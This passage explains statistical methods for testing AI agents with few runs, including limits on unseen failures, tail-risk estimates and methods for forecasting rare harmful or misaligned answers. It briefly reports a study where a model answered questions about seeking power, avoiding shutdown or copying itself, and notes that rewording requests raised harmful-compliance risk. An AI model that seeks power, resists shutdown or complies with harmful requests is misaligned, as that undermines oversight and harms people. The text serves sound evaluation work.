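A permutation test checks whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools all 60 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 30 and calculates the distance, then repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one. For a yes-or-no question with roughly even answers, the distance has to reach about 0.3 to be significant, so the test would usually miss a true distance of 0.2. The test assumes that answers are independent, so if the agent answered each of six questions five times, the tester has to keep each question's answers together when shuffling.

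A tester can also try to subtract the bias. The simplest correction takes the average distance between two samples from the same source and subtracts it from the measured distance. For the perfect agent, this gives 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, the correct value. But for the agent with a true distance of 0.30, it gives about 0.20, because the measured distance had almost no bias and the correction still subtracts 0.10.

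Statisticians have had the same difficulty with the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which squares the distance each piece of probability moves. *Stochastic Runge-Kutta Accelerates Langevin Monte Carlo and Beyond* (2019), a paper on sampling algorithms, gives a correction that is unbiased only when the two distributions are equal. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, proposed another that is also unbiased in that case, and proved that it overestimates the squared distance on average if one distribution is suitably more spread out than the other. This condition may often hold for people and language models, since people's answers tend to vary more, but a tester would have to check it.

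A bootstrap interval above zero is not evidence that the agent's distribution differs from the population's, though it would be for a difference between averages. The bootstrap resamples the observed answers, which adds a second layer of chance variation, so the resampled distances tend to be larger than the measured one. On a scale with many possible answers, two resampled groups almost never match exactly, so the interval will exclude zero even if the agent matches the population perfectly.

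Intervals are more useful for comparing groups of different sizes. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times for each of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States, and the researchers compared its answers with those of real survey respondents, who numbered as few as 10 in some groups. The bootstrap intervals were about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and less than 0.05 for those with more than 300 respondents.

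Czolgowski and Iyasele ranked groups by the lower end of the interval to find those that each model represented worst. The Polish model Bielik had a distance of 0.365, with an interval from 0.339 to 0.391, for American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. A group of ten people with a distance of 0.45 and an interval from 0.30 to 0.60 would rank below them, because its larger distance could more easily be due to chance.

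This rule is sensible for its purpose in the study, which was deciding where to spend money on retraining. It is less suitable for deciding which groups a model serves acceptably, because a small group can be badly misrepresented and still not rank high. A tester with that aim could use the upper end of the interval to choose which groups to survey further.

The intervals also leave out variation in the models' answers, because the researchers resampled only the human ones. This matters little for Bielik in this example, since it gave the same answer about 90% of the time, but it would matter a lot for an agent whose answers vary and that has only 30 runs.

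### Failures that never appeared

In the other sense of alignment, behaving as intended, the main worry is a failure too rare to appear in the test. The 9.5% limit given earlier for 30 independent runs without a failure is the failure rate p at which such a result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit for n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n, which gives 10% here. Both figures are one-sided limits. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval would extend to 11.6%, because half of its permitted 5% error is assigned to the lower limit, which can't go below zero.

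The limit is much higher if the runs aren't independent. With six scenarios, five runs of each and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the 30 runs carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the limit rises to 26%. If runs of the same scenario always ended the same way, there would be only six independent results and the limit would be 39%. A test without failures can't show which limit is right, because the correlation can't be estimated when every run has the same result.

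A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 97% chance of not appearing in 30 runs. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

### The worst 5% of 30 runs

Conditional value at risk, the average harm over the worst share of runs, has the same problem, though less obviously. The worst 5% of 30 runs is one and a half runs, so the estimate is an average of the harm in the two worst runs, with the second worst given half the weight of the worst.

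Consider an agent that causes a disaster, with a harm of 1, in 2% of runs and no harm in the rest. The worst 5% of its runs consists of that 2% plus another 3% without harm, so its true conditional value at risk is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. In 30 independent runs, the estimate can take only three values:

| Disasters in 30 runs | Chance | Estimated average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0 |
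| One | 33% | 0.67 |
| Two or more | 12% | 1.00 |

No test of this size can give the true value, and more than half show no risk. The estimates average 0.34, which is somewhat too low.

After 30 runs, a developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 9.5% of future runs under the same conditions will be worse than the worst of the 30. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 independent runs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Neither result limits how bad those worse runs could be.

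### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Several methods can estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in a direct count. Each relies on an assumption to make up for the missing runs, and most need access or data that a small test doesn't provide.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a bad response even if none appears. They call this chance p the query's elicitation probability and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

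log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit the line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score corresponds to a share of about 1/1,000. To predict the score of the riskiest query among 90,000, they extend the line to a share of 1/90,000.

They tested this on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

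The forecasting method did better in a test closer to alignment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The queries differed in the model's standing instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no test query had made a misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

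The method's main assumption is that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in real use. Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model. Testing 1,000 queries can also take many more than 1,000 model runs. For most of the misuse tests, the researchers calculated the chance of one specific output directly from the model's probabilities, but when they counted any useful answer as a failure, they had to sample each query 100 to 500 times. A developer with 30 scenarios would also have to fit the line to the top third of them, which is too large a share to represent the extreme end of the distribution.

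### Sampling from a less safe version

Other methods estimate the chance of a rare response to one fixed query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling. The researchers change the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and give each response a weight:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version).

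Here k is the number of responses, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version responds harmfully half the time and the original does so once in 10,000 attempts. The harmful responses will then have an average weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. Sampling 500 responses directly from the original would probably produce no harmful ones.

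On 313 harmful requests and five small open models, the weighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures because the researchers excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary samples contain no failure.

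The 10,000 samples also show that a single run can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they answered each request once, choosing the most probable word at each step. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

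The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial agents. It also needs a judge whose false-alarm rate is well below the failure rate being estimated. The tests covered single responses from models that don't reason at length, and the researchers leave conversations and agents to future work.

The wording of a request can also change the estimated risk. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one case, Llama's estimated risk rose from about one in ten million to more than one in four. An accurate estimate for one wording of a scenario may therefore be of little use for predicting the risk under another wording.

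Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of a model, but blend it with the original in steps and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They found that the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original grows, so they extend the line to the original. For example, if compliance were 10% at a share of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the estimate at 1.0 would be 0.001%. If the line bends after 0.8, this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

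The test used the model Qwen 3 4B and requests that it never complied with in 100 attempts. The aim was to identify the ones it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. However, this result only measures how well the estimates rank requests by risk, and the ranking would be just as good if every estimate were ten times too high. The finding supports using the method to decide which scenarios to examine more closely, but it is weaker support for publishing the estimates as failure rates.

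### Searching in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses, so an outside tester could use it without access to the weights. The tester starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates similar prompts whose results are at least as severe, and repeats. The estimated probability of a result at the target severity is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the last set that reaches the target. If the tester keeps the worst 10% three times and 20% of the last set reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

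The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the failure tested, excessively long responses, was fairly mild. It needs a graded measure of severity, because pass-or-fail results don't show which passing runs came closest to failing. The estimate also applies only to the artificial distribution that the random prompts are drawn from. Eshra and colleagues build this distribution from another language model's vocabulary, and they warn that their results are controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often failures occur in real use.

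### Limiting the tail instead of estimating it

A developer can also filter an agent's responses to keep its tail risk below a chosen limit. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with an automatic score and a set of prompts whose responses people have graded. For each possible cutoff on the automatic score, the method finds the worst human grade among each prompt's passing responses. It then calculates the conditional value at risk of these worst grades across all prompts and adds a margin for sampling error. The chosen cutoff is the loosest one that keeps this result, and the result for every stricter cutoff, below the limit.

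The automatic score can be quite inaccurate without breaking the guarantee, although a poor score makes the system reject more responses. In the experiments, the average harm stayed below the chosen limit on held-out prompts. But the experiments used 10,000 prompts with 40 responses each, and a toxicity classifier instead of human graders. The guarantee is approximate and approaches exactness only as the number of prompts grows. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution.

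For comparison, the researchers used an older, more cautious bound that holds at any sample size. It allows for an error of √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) in every quantile, where n is the number of prompts. For 30 prompts, this error is about 0.25, so the bound must treat the worst quarter of outcomes as if they had the maximum possible harm. It would need about 740 prompts to give any information about the worst 5%.

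### What can go wrong in fitting a tail

Fitting a curve to the worst results can produce convincing but false findings, even with thousands of observations. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of responses from four open models and looked for differences in the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme results become rarer. Three apparent discoveries failed checks that Zhou had fixed in advance.

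In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had used only the 100 results above the 95% quantile, though the fitted curve had passed a standard test.

The toxicity scores caused a different error because they were probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and many of the worst responses scored close to that limit. The fitted curves suggested heavy tails, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0. A judge's grades from 0 to 10 also have an upper limit, so they could cause the same error.

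The last false discovery depended on where the tail was taken to begin. Two models had clearly different tail indices at one of five possible starting points, but not at neighbouring ones. A developer who tried several starting points and published only the result from that one would have reported a difference that the data don't support.

Zhou also calculated that detecting a difference of 0.2 between two models' tail indices takes at least 7,860 prompts per model, and a difference of 0.1 takes at least 31,400. The tail index added nothing to the mean and the average of the worst 10%, but only two models were similar enough on those two measures for a fair comparison. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just below Zhou's minimum of 0.10, so the result doesn't rule out that the tail index is useful elsewhere. Jones and colleagues need less data partly because they assume the shape of the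 tail instead of estimating it, but their forecasts will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

### What to measure with a few dozen runs

When safe conduct is graded pass or fail, the mean is the best measure to estimate from a few dozen runs. It is unbiased, and the developer can put a valid interval around it. A tail measure would add no information, as the earlier comparison of agents A and B showed. If no runs failed, the upper limit on the failure rate is more informative than a score of 100%.

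The mean is also preferable for comparing an agent with people on yes-or-no questions. The distance between their answer distributions is then the absolute difference between their shares of yes answers. The developer might as well publish the signed difference, which is unbiased and shows which way the agent errs.

A distance score is worth calculating when answers have several levels and the developer suspects a large error in the spread. If people are split between 1 and 5 and the agent always answers 3, the score will be 0.50 even with only 30 answers from each side. Two groups of 30 people would score about 0.90 against each other, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But 30 answers can't separate an agent whose true score is 0.95 from one whose true score is 0.98. That takes hundreds or thousands of answers. In both cases, the developer also needs a baseline from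 people.

With 30 runs, an estimate of the worst 5% is rarely worth publishing. A developer who worries about rare disasters should grade how severe each failure was, publish the record of the worst run, and state the limit on what the test could have missed. Any money left over is probably better spent on a deliberate search for failures. A developer with access to the model's weights could instead use importance sampling to estimate the risk in two or three of the most dangerous scenarios, if the task is short enough to sample hundreds of times.
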